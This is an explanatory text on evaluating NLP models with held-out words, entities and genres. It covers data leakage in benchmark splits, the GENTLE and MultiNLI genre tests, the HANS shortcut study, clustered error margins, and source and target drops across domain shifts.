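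On the development set, 93% of the links that deep-coref made between two common nouns joined a pair of head words that occurred in the training set, as did 80% of its links between two proper names. These figures alone do not show that the system depends on memory, since the pairs may be common in the text. Stanford's rule-based system, which learns nothing from the training data, also produced a high share of seen pairs, though a lower one than deep-coref.

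A better comparison is the share of true links that the system found in each group. Moosavi and Strube do not report this share, but their counts of correct and missed links allow a rough estimate. For common nouns, deep-coref found about 60% of the true links whose pair occurred in training and about 21% of the others. For proper names, the figures are about 81% and 61%. Moosavi and Strube used a separate tool to count the missed links, which makes the estimates less precise, but this is unlikely to explain the nearly threefold difference for common nouns.

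Deep-coref's lead over the rule-based system also almost disappeared on WikiCoref, a corpus of Wikipedia articles labelled under the same guidelines as OntoNotes. Deep-coref led by 65.6 to 55.6 on the standard test set, but by only 53.1 to 51.8 on WikiCoref. Two older trained systems scored below the rule-based system on WikiCoref.

### Splits that forbid shared words

Scoring seen and unseen items separately does not change the training data. A stricter design divides the data so that the training and test sets share no relevant words. An entity-disjoint split puts each name in only one of the two sets, and a lemma-disjoint split keeps all forms of a dictionary word (lemma) in the same set.

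Lemma splits matter most for morphological inflection, the task of producing a form such as *walked* from the lemma *walk* and the feature "past". *Morphological Inflection* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of test item:

| Lemma in training? | Features in training? | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, with other lemmas | Combine two known parts |
| Yes | No | Produce a new kind of form for a known word |
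| No | Yes | Apply a known pattern to a new word |
| No | No | Generalise in both directions |

A random split mixes these kinds in random proportions, so the average score depends on the mixture. A model that has seen the Spanish form *tengo* ("I have") already has the irregular stem it needs for the subjunctive *tenga*. A lemma split removes that help by allowing only the kinds in the last two rows of the table. *Morphological Inflection* argues that children learning a language and models in use need to generalise to both new lemmas and new features, because most words occur in only a few of their possible forms.

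New lemmas aren't always harder. In *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (2020), systems received unlabelled text and a list of lemmas, and had to produce all the forms of each lemma. The organisers expected better results on lemmas that occurred in the text. For the two baseline systems the difference was at most 0.12 percentage points on average, and one competing system did better on the lemmas that did not occur. The expected advantage may be missing because seeing a word in raw text helps much less than seeing its labelled forms.

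In tasks about pairs of words, an experiment's conclusion can depend on which words are held out. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe to decide from BERT's word vectors whether one word is a hypernym of another, as *animal* is of *dog*. The probe's accuracy was above 90% when only the hypernym was missing from its training data, but below 60%, not far from chance, when both words were missing. The easier split would suggest that BERT's vectors clearly encode the relation, but Ravichander and colleagues concluded from the harder one that the vectors do not encode it consistently. A probe can apparently do well by learning which individual words tend to appear in positive examples, without comparing the two words.

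Such splits lose a lot of data. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 80% of words to training and 20% to testing, and keeps a pair only if both its words are on the same side. The training set receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs and the test set receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 32% have one word on each side, so the evaluator has to discard them. The same happens to sentences with several names in an entity-disjoint split, and the loss grows with the number of names per sentence.

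The pairs that survive may also be unrepresentative. Synonyms mostly come in small groups, which an evaluator can keep whole. Hypernyms form long chains, such as *dog* to *animal* to *organism*, and in a full taxonomy nearly every noun descends from the same root, so any split of the words breaks some of these links. A general word such as *animal* is the hypernym of hundreds of others, so the side that receives it gets many more hypernym pairs, and the other side loses every pair that contains it. The test set can therefore contain a different mixture of relations from the original data, and a lower score may partly reflect that difference.

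### Holding out the wrong thing

A split can keep the training and test groups separate and still leak the answers. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) gives an example from a project to judge the urgency of medical complaints in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program generated the first corpus, a million rows in four languages, from 184 short phrases about symptoms. It added a greeting, a time expression and a closing line to each phrase, so one complaint could appear in hundreds of slightly different messages, all with the same urgency label.

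One of the project's two evaluation splits held out whole "families" of rows, but all 114,321 test rows contained a phrase that also occurred in training. The phrase determined the label, so a lookup table of phrases could have scored 100%. The checks that people looked at showed only that no family was in both training and test, and that no test message appeared word for word in training. The file describing the split had a field that recorded the phrase overlap from the beginning, but nobody read it.

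The held-out unit must therefore be the part of the input that determines the label. In KinyaMed that is the symptom phrase, so adding new greetings to a phrase seen in training tests very little. In other tasks it may be the template. For example, if a program generates questions by putting different city names into "How do I get from X to Y?" and the label is the type of question, the evaluator has to hold out the template. Holding out only cities would leave the wording that determines the label in the training data.

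Finding the right unit to split on automatically can be impossible. For the second version of the corpus, Bayizere grouped phrases whenever one contained another, and kept each group on one side of the split. This still separated phrases that described the same complaint, one in the patient's words and one in a relative's. The two versions of "fever with a rash all over the body" share only 40% of their words, and the project's near-duplicate filter needed 85% to match them. By one count, which Bayizere can no longer reproduce, the grouping had separated the two versions for 60 of 61 complaints. Using the authors' own record of which phrases belonged to the same complaint fixed this, but anyone who received the corpus as a plain list of sentences would not have had that record.

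The correct split also showed how little the corpus contained. The final test set had 17,942 rows, but they came from only nine sentences, of which four were critical, four urgent and one routine. If the model misclassified one of the critical sentences in every frame, recall on critical cases would fall by about 25 points. Bayizere's own evaluation software does not report results on so few sentences.

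Plain duplicates cause similar trouble in published benchmarks. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) checked a collection of German–English translations from five domains, used to test how well translation systems adapt. Koehn and Knowles published one split of it in 2017, and Müller and colleagues published another in 2019. The table shows the share of test sentences whose English side also occurred in the training data, and the number of training pairs in the later split before and after Aharoni and Goldberg cleaned it.

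| Domain | Test in training, 2017 split | Test in training, 2019 split | Training pairs before | Training pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.6% | 30.5% | 1,104,752 | 248,099 |
| Law | 32.5% | 48.3% | 715,372 | 467,309 |
| IT | 50.9% | 51.8% | 378,477 | 222,927 |
| Koran | 0% | 97.5% | 533,128 | 17,982 |
| Subtitles | 9.0% | 23.9% | 22,508,639 | 14,458,058 |

In the 2017 split, 98.8% of the IT development sentences also occurred in training. Aharoni and Goldberg warn that such a development set favours memorisation, so a developer may pick the most overfitted version of a model. The duplicates also distort comparisons between domains. A system trained on legal text has already seen up to half of the legal test sentences but probably few of the medical ones. This inflates its legal score and makes the drop to the medical domain look larger than the difference between the domains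 would justify.

To remove the overlap, Aharoni and Goldberg made a new split with no shared sentences and allowed only one translation of each sentence. The Koran corpus shrank by 97%, so nearly all of its apparent size was repetition. Removing repeats is less clearly harmless for software manuals, because the same menu labels and warnings recur in real work and a translator would be right to reuse the old translation.

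### Vocabulary a model should know

Memorised vocabulary is often real knowledge of the language or the world. In the sentence "Guangzhou has grown quickly, and the city is now a major port", a reader who has never heard of Guangzhou has to guess from context that it is a city, while one who knows the name can be sure. Moosavi and Strube accept that a coreference system may learn such facts from pairs like *Guangzhou* and *the city*, and they say they are not arguing against word features. They worry about how far this knowledge extends. On the development set, deep-coref linked the word *country* to another noun or name 31 times, and every time the other expression had occurred in training. It is unclear how the system would treat a country that the training data never mentioned.

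They recommend using word vectors more to describe the context and less to describe the expressions themselves. They also suggest that dropping rare words from the features may help. One system in their comparison ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times in training, and its score fell less than cort's when they removed the Bible.

A test with no shared vocabulary can be unfair in two ways. It gives no credit for common words that any competent user of the language would know, and it is unrealistic, because even a very unfamiliar text contains many known words. Stanford NER recognised 66% of the unseen names in OntoNotes newswire, but its users would have seen it recognise 81% of all names. But coreference systems and name taggers often have to work in fields where nobody has labelled any text, and there the score on unseen items may be more relevant.

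"Unseen" also means only that a word is absent from the labelled data. When Moosavi and Strube gave deep-coref random vectors for the WikiCoref words that OntoNotes lacked, its score fell from 53.1 to 51.0. The ordinary vectors had contained some information about those words from unlabelled text, and the same words may appear thousands of times in a modern model's pretraining data.

If an evaluator reports the scores on seen and unseen items separately, readers can weight them to match their own text. Someone who expects 30% of names to be unseen can put the two OntoNotes figures into the formula and estimate a recall of about 86%. The estimate assumes that both rates stay the same on the new text. That may be reasonable for next month's issue of the same newspaper, but in Augenstein and colleagues' test across corpora, it was the score on seen names that fell sharply.

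## New genres labelled under the same guidelines

Different labelling rules may have caused part of the drop in Augenstein and colleagues' test across corpora. An evaluator can avoid most of that problem by having one team label new genres under the training corpus's guidelines. The labels then mean the same thing in the training and test data, as they do when someone re-divides a single corpus, but the test text is new. This labelling is slow, so the test sets are usually small, and the new texts may still be harder than the old ones for any reader.

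### Choosing the new genres

*GENTLE* (Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues, 2023) added eight genres to GUM, a richly labelled English corpus from Georgetown University. GUM then covered twelve genres, including news, fiction, interviews, travel guides and Reddit posts. The team looked for texts as different from these as possible and chose dictionary entries, live commentary on esports (competitive video games), legal documents, medical notes, poetry, mathematical proofs, course syllabuses and threat letters.

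To see how different the new genres were, the researchers described each of the 20 genres with 25 numbers summarising sentence length, vocabulary and how often each label occurs, then grouped genres with similar profiles. Proofs were farthest from all the others. Threat letters were closest to Reddit posts, and poetry was closest to fiction. The method needs human labels for the new text, so researchers can use it to describe a finished test set but not to pick genres in advance.

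Almost every genre in GENTLE comes from a single source. All the syllabuses are from GitHub, a site for sharing software, and all the poems are from Wikisource. A low score on the syllabuses may therefore reflect the habits of people who post on GitHub as well as the form of a syllabus.

Some evidence suggests that a text's source matters a lot. In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) sorted 8.5 billion words of Wikipedia pages and academic papers into 145 narrow domains within 22 broad ones. They trained the language model GPT-2 further on one domain and measured its perplexity on others. Perplexity is roughly how uncertain the model is about each next word, so lower is better. On Wikipedia's mathematics pages, sharing a source helped more than sharing a topic. Models adapted to other Wikipedia topics averaged 22.7, while a model adapted to mathematics papers scored 29.6, worse than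 GPT-2 without any adaptation (26.6). No annotators were involved, so labelling mismatch cannot explain this result.

Some documents belong to two domains. Wikipedia's page on biotechnology falls under both biology and engineering, so if it were in the biology test set, it might also be in the training data of a model trained on engineering. Reid and colleagues therefore build their evaluation sets only from pages that belong to a single domain at a given level, such as "Computer", which belongs only to computing. This prevents leakage but leaves only clear-cut cases in the test set, so two domains may look further apart than they would on ordinary pages.

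### Scores on the eight genres

GENTLE has 17,797 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 26 documents. Aoyama and colleagues labelled it themselves, and all the annotators had already worked with every kind of label in GUM. They then trained leading systems of the time on GUM's training set of 160,700 tokens and tested them on GUM's test set and on GENTLE. In the table, parsing is measured by labelled attachment score, coreference by CoNLL F1, and entities by F1 for finding and classifying expressions that refer to things, whether or not they are names.

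| Test text | Documents | Words absent from GUM | Parsing | Coreference | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUM test part | 24 | – | 87.2 | 66.1 | 76.9 |
| Threat letters | 5 | 5% | 82.8 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| Esports | 2 | 8% | 78.8 | 43.6 | 67.5 |
| Medical notes | 4 | 22% | 77.6 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| Legal documents | 2 | 17% | 74.0 | 33.1 | 63.9 |
| Poetry | 5 | 11% | 71.7 | 43.3 | 71.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 3 | 11% | 70.8 | 9.7 | 65.9 |
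| Proofs | 3 | 24% | 65.6 | 30.5 | 82.7 |
| Syllabuses | 2 | 24% | 59.9 | 23.3 | 74.7 |
| All of GENTLE | 26 | – | 72.4 | 34.7 | 72.7 |

Parsing scores fell in every genre, by between 4 and 27 points. They fell most on syllabuses, partly because the parser had to divide plain text into tokens itself, and bullet points, numbering and abbreviations made this difficult. Its token F1 was 91.5 on syllabuses and 99.6 on GUM. A word with the wrong boundaries cannot get the right head, so tokenisation errors account for some of the 27-point drop.

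Coreference scores fell by almost half. Dictionary entries contain few pronouns, which are the easiest expressions to link, while threat letters are full of *I* and *you*. In a commentary on the game Fortnite, the system grouped two players, Kreo and Maufin, as one entity. The three scores averaged in CoNLL F1 fell by very different amounts. MUC, which counts only the links between expressions, fell from 76.4 to 60.9, and on threat letters it was higher than on GUM. CEAF, which pairs the system's groups with the true ones, fell from 57.2 to 9.8. CEAF includes entities with a single mention, which MUC leaves out, so the system may have lost many of its CEAF points on those. For someone who cares mainly about links, the drop is about half as large as the drop in CoNLL F1.

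Entity recognition fell by only four points, and was better on proofs than on GUM. More than 96% of the entities in proofs have the type "abstract", and many are variables such as *x*, which are easy to find. Proofs also tie for the highest share of unseen words, but this did no visible harm here. GUM's news texts scored 68.6, below the average for the new genres, although the system had trained on news. For this task, a genre's difficulty seems to matter more than whether the system trained on it.

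The ranking of genres also changes with the task. Legal documents have the lowest entity score but the highest score for discourse parsing, which works out how the statements in a text relate to each other (for instance, that one gives the cause of another). The discourse parser scored 51.5 on legal documents, 49.6 on GUM and 29.3 on esports.

Unseen vocabulary explains part of the parsing results. Across the eight genres, the correlation between the share of unseen words and the parsing score is about −0.70. Medical notes are the main exception, and without them the correlation is about −0.89. In medical notes, 22% of words are unseen, compared with 11% in poetry, yet the parser scored six points higher on the notes. This may be because an unknown drug name, as in "Prilosec 20 mg b.i.d.", has few places to attach, while poets put familiar words into unfamiliar structures.

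### Comparing the system with a second annotator

Some of these texts are also difficult for people. To measure this, Aoyama and colleagues had a second person label the opening of a document in each genre, about 230 tokens each and 1,838 in all, and compared those labels with the reference labels. The table gives labelled attachment scores on these snippets. The parser received the correct tokens for the snippets, which is one reason its scores differ from those on the full texts.

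| Snippet | Second annotator | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat letters | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| Syllabuses | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| Poetry | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Medical notes | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| Proofs | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| Legal documents | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Esports | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| Dictionary entries | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| All | 84.7 | 76.2 |

The average gap of 8.5 points comes mostly from two genres, dictionary entries and proofs. On the other six, the parser was only 3.4 points behind the second annotator on average. Dictionary entries were hard for both because they open with technical notation and foreign words, so a good part of the parser's low score there probably reflects hard text. Proofs were no harder than average for the annotator, but the parser was 33 points behind, which looks much more like a failure to generalise.

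Labelling mismatch can't be fully ruled out, even for proofs. Written guidelines never cover everything, so a team has to extend them when it meets new material. In the legal snippet, the two annotators disagreed about the head of "410 U.S. 113", the reference for a Supreme Court case. One chose the case number and the other chose the volume. If the team had instead agreed on a new convention, say for attaching symbols such as ≤, both annotators would have followed it, but the parser could not have learned it from GUM. The annotators would then agree closely, and the parser's errors would look like a failure to generalise.

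In part-of-speech tagging, the system matched the reference labels better than the second annotator did on both the legal snippet (95.4% against 93.5%) and the medical one (97.6% against 94.8%), although researchers often call human agreement a ceiling on what a system can score. The legal difference is about four words out of 230. The human scores are probably somewhat too low, because the second annotator worked without the automatic consistency checks that the reference labels had gone through. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, advises researchers to report confidence intervals with their agreement scores. For the legal snippet, a simple interval is about three points either way.

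Systems can exceed human agreement on larger samples too. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for a source that establishes agreement as an upper limit and found none. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that had exceeded it. To see how this can happen, suppose two annotators independently give the more common answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A model that always gives the more common answer agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because it doesn't reproduce their random variation.

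*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports the same effect in simulations with two noisy annotators and a simple classifier trained on their labels. The annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58, and the classifier's F1 against them was 0.67. Across simulations, model scores tended to be higher when agreement was higher (correlation 0.48). Agreement can therefore indicate how hard a text is, but a system that reaches the same score may still have room to improve.

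A system can score above the second annotator without being better than people at the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that many such comparisons are unfair to the humans. In GENTLE, the tagger had trained on 160,700 tokens of the team's finished labels, and the score measures how closely the tagger and the second annotator each reproduce that team's decisions.

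### Held-out genres with almost no drop

The largest experiment of this kind found hardly any drop. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether, given one sentence (the premise), a second (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The premises come from ten genres, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The three labels and the procedure were the same for every genre, apart from small changes to the instructions.

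Five genres (fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone calls and travel guides) appear in both the training and test sets. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, the official report on the September 11 attacks, and the language magazine *Verbatim*. Williams and colleagues call the familiar genres "matched" and the new ones "mismatched". Each genre has 2,000 test pairs. ESIM, their strongest model, scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. Of the two simpler models, one scored 0.3 points lower on the mismatched genres and the other scored the same on both.

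With about 10,000 pairs on each side, the margin of error on ESIM's difference is a little over one point, so a large drop would have been detectable. The genres differ in difficulty, but not according to whether the model had trained on them. ESIM's lowest score was on *Slate* (67.9%), a training genre, and its second highest was on letters (74.7%), a new one.

The choice of genres probably explains much of this. Williams and colleagues avoided material that untrained annotators would find too difficult and removed formulae, bibliographies and lists, the kinds of text that make proofs and syllabuses hard in GENTLE. Some of the new genres also closely resemble a training genre. A simple model trained only on telephone calls scored almost a point higher on face-to-face conversations than on telephone calls. Crowd workers also wrote every hypothesis to similar instructions, so the hypotheses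 paired with text from new genres were not themselves in a new genre.

The same ESIM did much worse on image captions. Williams and colleagues tested it on SNLI, an older inference corpus whose premises are all captions, and it scored 60.7%, while an ESIM trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Part of that gap may come from labelling, because the instructions for SNLI relied on every sentence describing a concrete scene. Still, if a benchmark had held out captions instead of letters, readers might have drawn the opposite conclusion about how well these models generalise.

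### A shortcut that works in every genre

A small drop between genres does not show that a model has learned the task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were using shortcuts, such as answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. The results below are for BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI.

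| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis ... | Pair on which it fails | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | *The doctors visited the lawyer.* / *The lawyer visited the doctors.* | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | *The judges heard the actors resigned.* / *The judges heard the actors.* | 99% | 4% |
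| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | *If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist.* / *The actor slept.* | 98% | 16% |

ESIM, which had transferred well to new genres, scored 2% or less on all three kinds of misleading pair. BERT's six scores average about 55%, which looks like guessing, but the separate scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time.

Unseen vocabulary is an unlikely cause, because McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction. People also find the pairs somewhat harder. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists averaged 97%. Unlike the models, the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

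Training did little to discourage the first shortcut, which gives the right answer for 2,158 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs and the wrong answer for 261. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this imbalance comes from the way crowd workers write hypotheses rather than from any one genre. If so, the shortcut works as well in the mismatched genres as in the matched ones, and comparing the two could not have exposed it.

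After 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates were added to its training data, BERT labelled nearly every HANS pair correctly, so it was capable of making the distinction. Some of that improvement probably came from memorising templates. When certain templates were left out of the extra training data, BERT did well on some of them and scored 0% on others.

HANS tests for one weakness, which the evaluator has to suspect beforehand. Its examples aren't sampled from text that people write, and its scores don't predict how often a 2019 model would fail on real text. A held-out genre can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but only those that occur in its texts.

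### The margin of error for a small genre

The parsing score of 59.9% for syllabuses rests on 2,431 tokens. If these were independent of each other, the standard error would be

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.599 × 0.401 / 2,431) ≈ 0.010

and the usual 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors would be about 2 points either way. But the tokens come from only two documents. A parser that misreads the numbering in one syllabus will probably repeat the mistake on every line, so the second hundred lines add much less information than the first.

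Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such data. It adds a term for how far the items within a group succeed or fail together:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score of item i in group c and s̄ is the overall average. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the simple one.

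If the parser scored 55% on one syllabus and 65% on the other, and the two were equally long, the clustered formula would give a standard error of about 3.5 points and a margin of 7, which is still too narrow. If the parser had scored 60% on both, the formula would give a margin of zero, as though all syllabuses were alike. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which both the simple and the clustered intervals were unreliable on small test sets. The textbook interval for the mean of two observations, 55 and 65, is 64 points either way, which covers every possible score.

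Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about how much the groups vary. With two documents, though, the interval's width would depend mostly on that assumption.

GENTLE's main result holds despite this uncertainty. Parsing scores in all eight genres were below GUM's average, which would happen once in 256 times if each genre were equally likely to score above or below it. Dictionary entries, poetry and legal documents scored within about three points of each other, so their order could easily change with different documents. The six-point lead of medical notes over poetry is suggestive but not firm, because it is based on four documents of medical notes and five of poetry.

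Spreading the same amount of labelling over more documents would make the margin of error much smaller. If parsing accuracy varies between syllabuses with a standard deviation of 5 points, two documents of 1,200 tokens give a margin of about 7 points, and twenty excerpts of 120 tokens give about 3. But GENTLE also has to cover coreference and discourse, and short excerpts are of little use for those tasks because links can run through a whole text. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) still uses GENTLE as GUM's out-of-domain test, because GUM's ordinary test texts come from the same sources as its training texts. GUM has since grown to sixteen genres, but its official split still has only two test documents per genre, according to *Worth Their Weights?* (2026).

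## Training and testing on every pair of domains

If every domain has enough labelled text for training, an evaluator can measure the domains' difficulty directly by training one model on each domain and testing every model on all of them. With *D* domains, this takes *D* training runs and gives a matrix of *D*² scores, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The in-domain scores lie on the diagonal. The rows and columns can also be corpora, as with French taggers, or varieties of a language, as with Bavarian and standard German. The GENTLE team had labelled only a few thousand words each of syllabuses and proofs, too few to train a parser, so it instead used a second annotator to judge how hard those genres were.

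### Source drop and target drop

Three scores describe a shift from a source domain S to a target domain T. Calderon and colleagues write SS for the score of a model that trains and tests on the source, TT for one that trains and tests on the target, and ST for one that trains on the source and tests on the target. They define two drops:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Adding and subtracting TT in the first equation gives

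SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The source drop therefore equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-domain scores. That difference does not involve the transferred model. A positive value usually means the target text is harder.

In one example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C.

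| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The source drop is 15 points on both B and C, but the target drops differ. On B, a locally trained model would score only five points higher than the model from A, and the other ten points reflect harder text. On C, the model from A already beats the local one. The source drop measures how far the advertised score overstates performance on a user's text, and the target drop measures how much the user could gain by paying for local labels.

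The target drop controls for harder text but not for labelling mismatch. Only the local model learns the target's annotation guidelines, so differences in guidelines between the domains increase the target drop just as a failure to generalise does. The two training sets also have to be similar in size, or the drop will partly reflect the difference in the amount of training data.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue for the same kind of comparison in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. One task is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test regions, even a model trained there will score lower. They had too little data to train on the test regions alone, so they replaced part of the training set with an equal number of images from those regions.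 The model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3% on the test regions, and the one trained on the original set scored 49.6%. The difference of 13.7 points approximates a target drop but may understate it, because the mixed model had to fit both sets of regions.

### Four outcomes of a shift

Calderon and colleagues sort shifts into four scenarios by whether each drop is positive or negative:

| Scenario | Transferred score (ST) | Source drop | Target drop |
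|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Below both in-domain scores | Positive | Positive |
| Observed | Below SS, above TT | Positive | Negative |
| Unobserved | Above SS, below TT | Negative | Positive |
| No Challenge | Above both in-domain scores | Negative | Negative |

The Unobserved scenario is easy to miss in practice. The model scores higher in the new domain than in its training domain, so its users have no reason to suspect that a model trained on the new domain would score even higher.

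A source drop can also be negative for reasons unrelated to language. In *Data Curation Matters* (2025), class imbalance made three of four models more accurate on data from Puerto Rico than on data from California, where their training data came from. When one label dominates a test set, a model can score well by choosing that label most of the time.

A model trained on a different domain could beat one trained on the test domain itself. Calderon and colleagues imagine one model trained on elementary mathematics problems and another trained on graduate ones. The graduate problems may be so hard that the second model learns almost nothing from them and can't solve even the few easy ones, which the first model can.

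*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) gives an example from a system that predicts how experts rate counselling sessions. The rank correlation between its predictions and the expert ratings averaged 0.53 when the system trained on two corpora and was tested on the third, and 0.42 when it trained and was tested on the same corpus. Scoring both versions on identical test sessions reduced the advantage of training on the other corpora to 0.065, but the advantage was still positive in 19 of 20 splits and persisted in a check that controlled for the amount of training data.

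### Seven tasks and 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues ran more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. Twelve were fine-tuned and had 60 to 737 million parameters. The other nine were large language models given an instruction and a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot models), so their "training domain" is the domain of those examples. Each of the seven tasks has five or six domains, mostly different topics, with equal amounts of training data.

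The table gives results for two of the larger fine-tuned models. It shows F1 scores for RoBERTa-large on the first four tasks and BERTScores for T5-large on the others. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Task | Average in-domain | Average transferred | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
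| Inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Opinions on aspects of a product | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing questions | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Summarising | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Writing titles | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The average drop has only one column because the two kinds of drop have the same average over a full matrix. Each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the differences in difficulty cancel out.

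The largest drop by far, 24 points, is in the task of finding which aspects of a product or service a review mentions and whether the reviewer's opinion of each is good or bad. Calderon and colleagues chose shifts of topic partly to avoid differences in annotation guidelines, but for this task they merged datasets from several annotation projects, so inconsistent labelling may account for some of the drop. The sentiment task has the next largest drop, and its data combine product reviews with a separate collection of airline reviews. The other five tasks each use a single dataset divided by topic or genre, and their average drops are 1.5 points or less.

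Among fine-tuned models, the Classic scenario accounts for more than half of shifts in most tasks. All four scenarios are common among few-shot models, and among fine-tuned models on the two question tasks. If the three scores fell in random order, a third of shifts would be Classic, a third No Challenge and a sixth each of the other two scenarios. Calderon and colleagues find that the actual shares differ significantly from this baseline in 13 of 14 tests. The exception is few-shot question answering, where the p-value of 0.004 is slightly above their corrected threshold of 0.0036.

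However, random order is a doubtful baseline when domains differ in difficulty. If the training domain made no difference, the transferred score would fall slightly above or below the target's in-domain score by chance, and each scenario would account for about a quarter of shifts. The fine-tuned models' large Classic share is still good evidence that changing domain hurts them. The more even mixture of scenarios among few-shot models could arise even if the domain of the examples had no effect.

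Larger fine-tuned models scored higher both in-domain and after transfer, and their scores tended to drop less, especially in classification. On inference, the average drop was 2.6 points for RoBERTa-base and 1.5 for RoBERTa-large, which has almost three times as many parameters. More training data also raised both scores, but it increased the drops in summarising and writing titles, probably because the models became more closely fitted to their source domain.

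One experiment suggests that vocabulary contributes to the drops. A language model stores a vector for each word or piece of a word, and fine-tuning normally changes the vectors for those in the training text. Calderon and colleagues kept all these vectors fixed while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on sentiment. The model's in-domain score stayed at 95.1, its average drop fell from 3.5 to 3.0 points, and its worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0. On inference, the average drop also shrank slightly, but the worst drops grew a little.

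Label proportions also affect the results. In the main question-answering data, 20% of the questions in every domain have no answer. When Calderon and colleagues let this share vary between 5% and 40%, the average drop for RoBERTa-large barely changed, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points.

They tested the best fine-tuned model for each task and GPT-4, a 2023 model, on the same examples from three domains per task. Each GPT-4 prompt included four worked examples.

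| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, transferred | GPT-4, in-domain | GPT-4, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Opinions on aspects | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Summarising | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
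| Writing titles | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

GPT-4's scores dropped much less, presumably because four examples tie a model to a domain less closely than thousands do. But a small drop doesn't guarantee a good score. On question answering, GPT-4 lost nothing when the domain changed but still scored 12 points below the transferred fine-tuned model. After transfer, GPT-4 led on three of the seven tasks, including opinions about aspects, where its lead was less than a point.

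### Do challenge sets exaggerate the problem?

A challenge set is a set of test examples that researchers choose or construct to be difficult. Calderon and colleagues argue that such sets make models look less robust than they are, because researchers usually report only the source drop, which increases when the shift is to harder text. They illustrate this with a made-up matrix for domains A, B and C, where the source drop averages 15 points over the three shifts to a harder domain and 2.5 points over all six shifts.

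In their measurements, the difference between the in-domain scores accounts for 75–96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops in five of the seven tasks. It accounts for only 34% on sentiment and 27% on opinions about aspects, the two tasks with the largest average drops. The high percentages are partly due to arithmetic, since the source drop is the sum of that difference and the target drop. If the target drop hardly varies, the difference must account for nearly all the variation.

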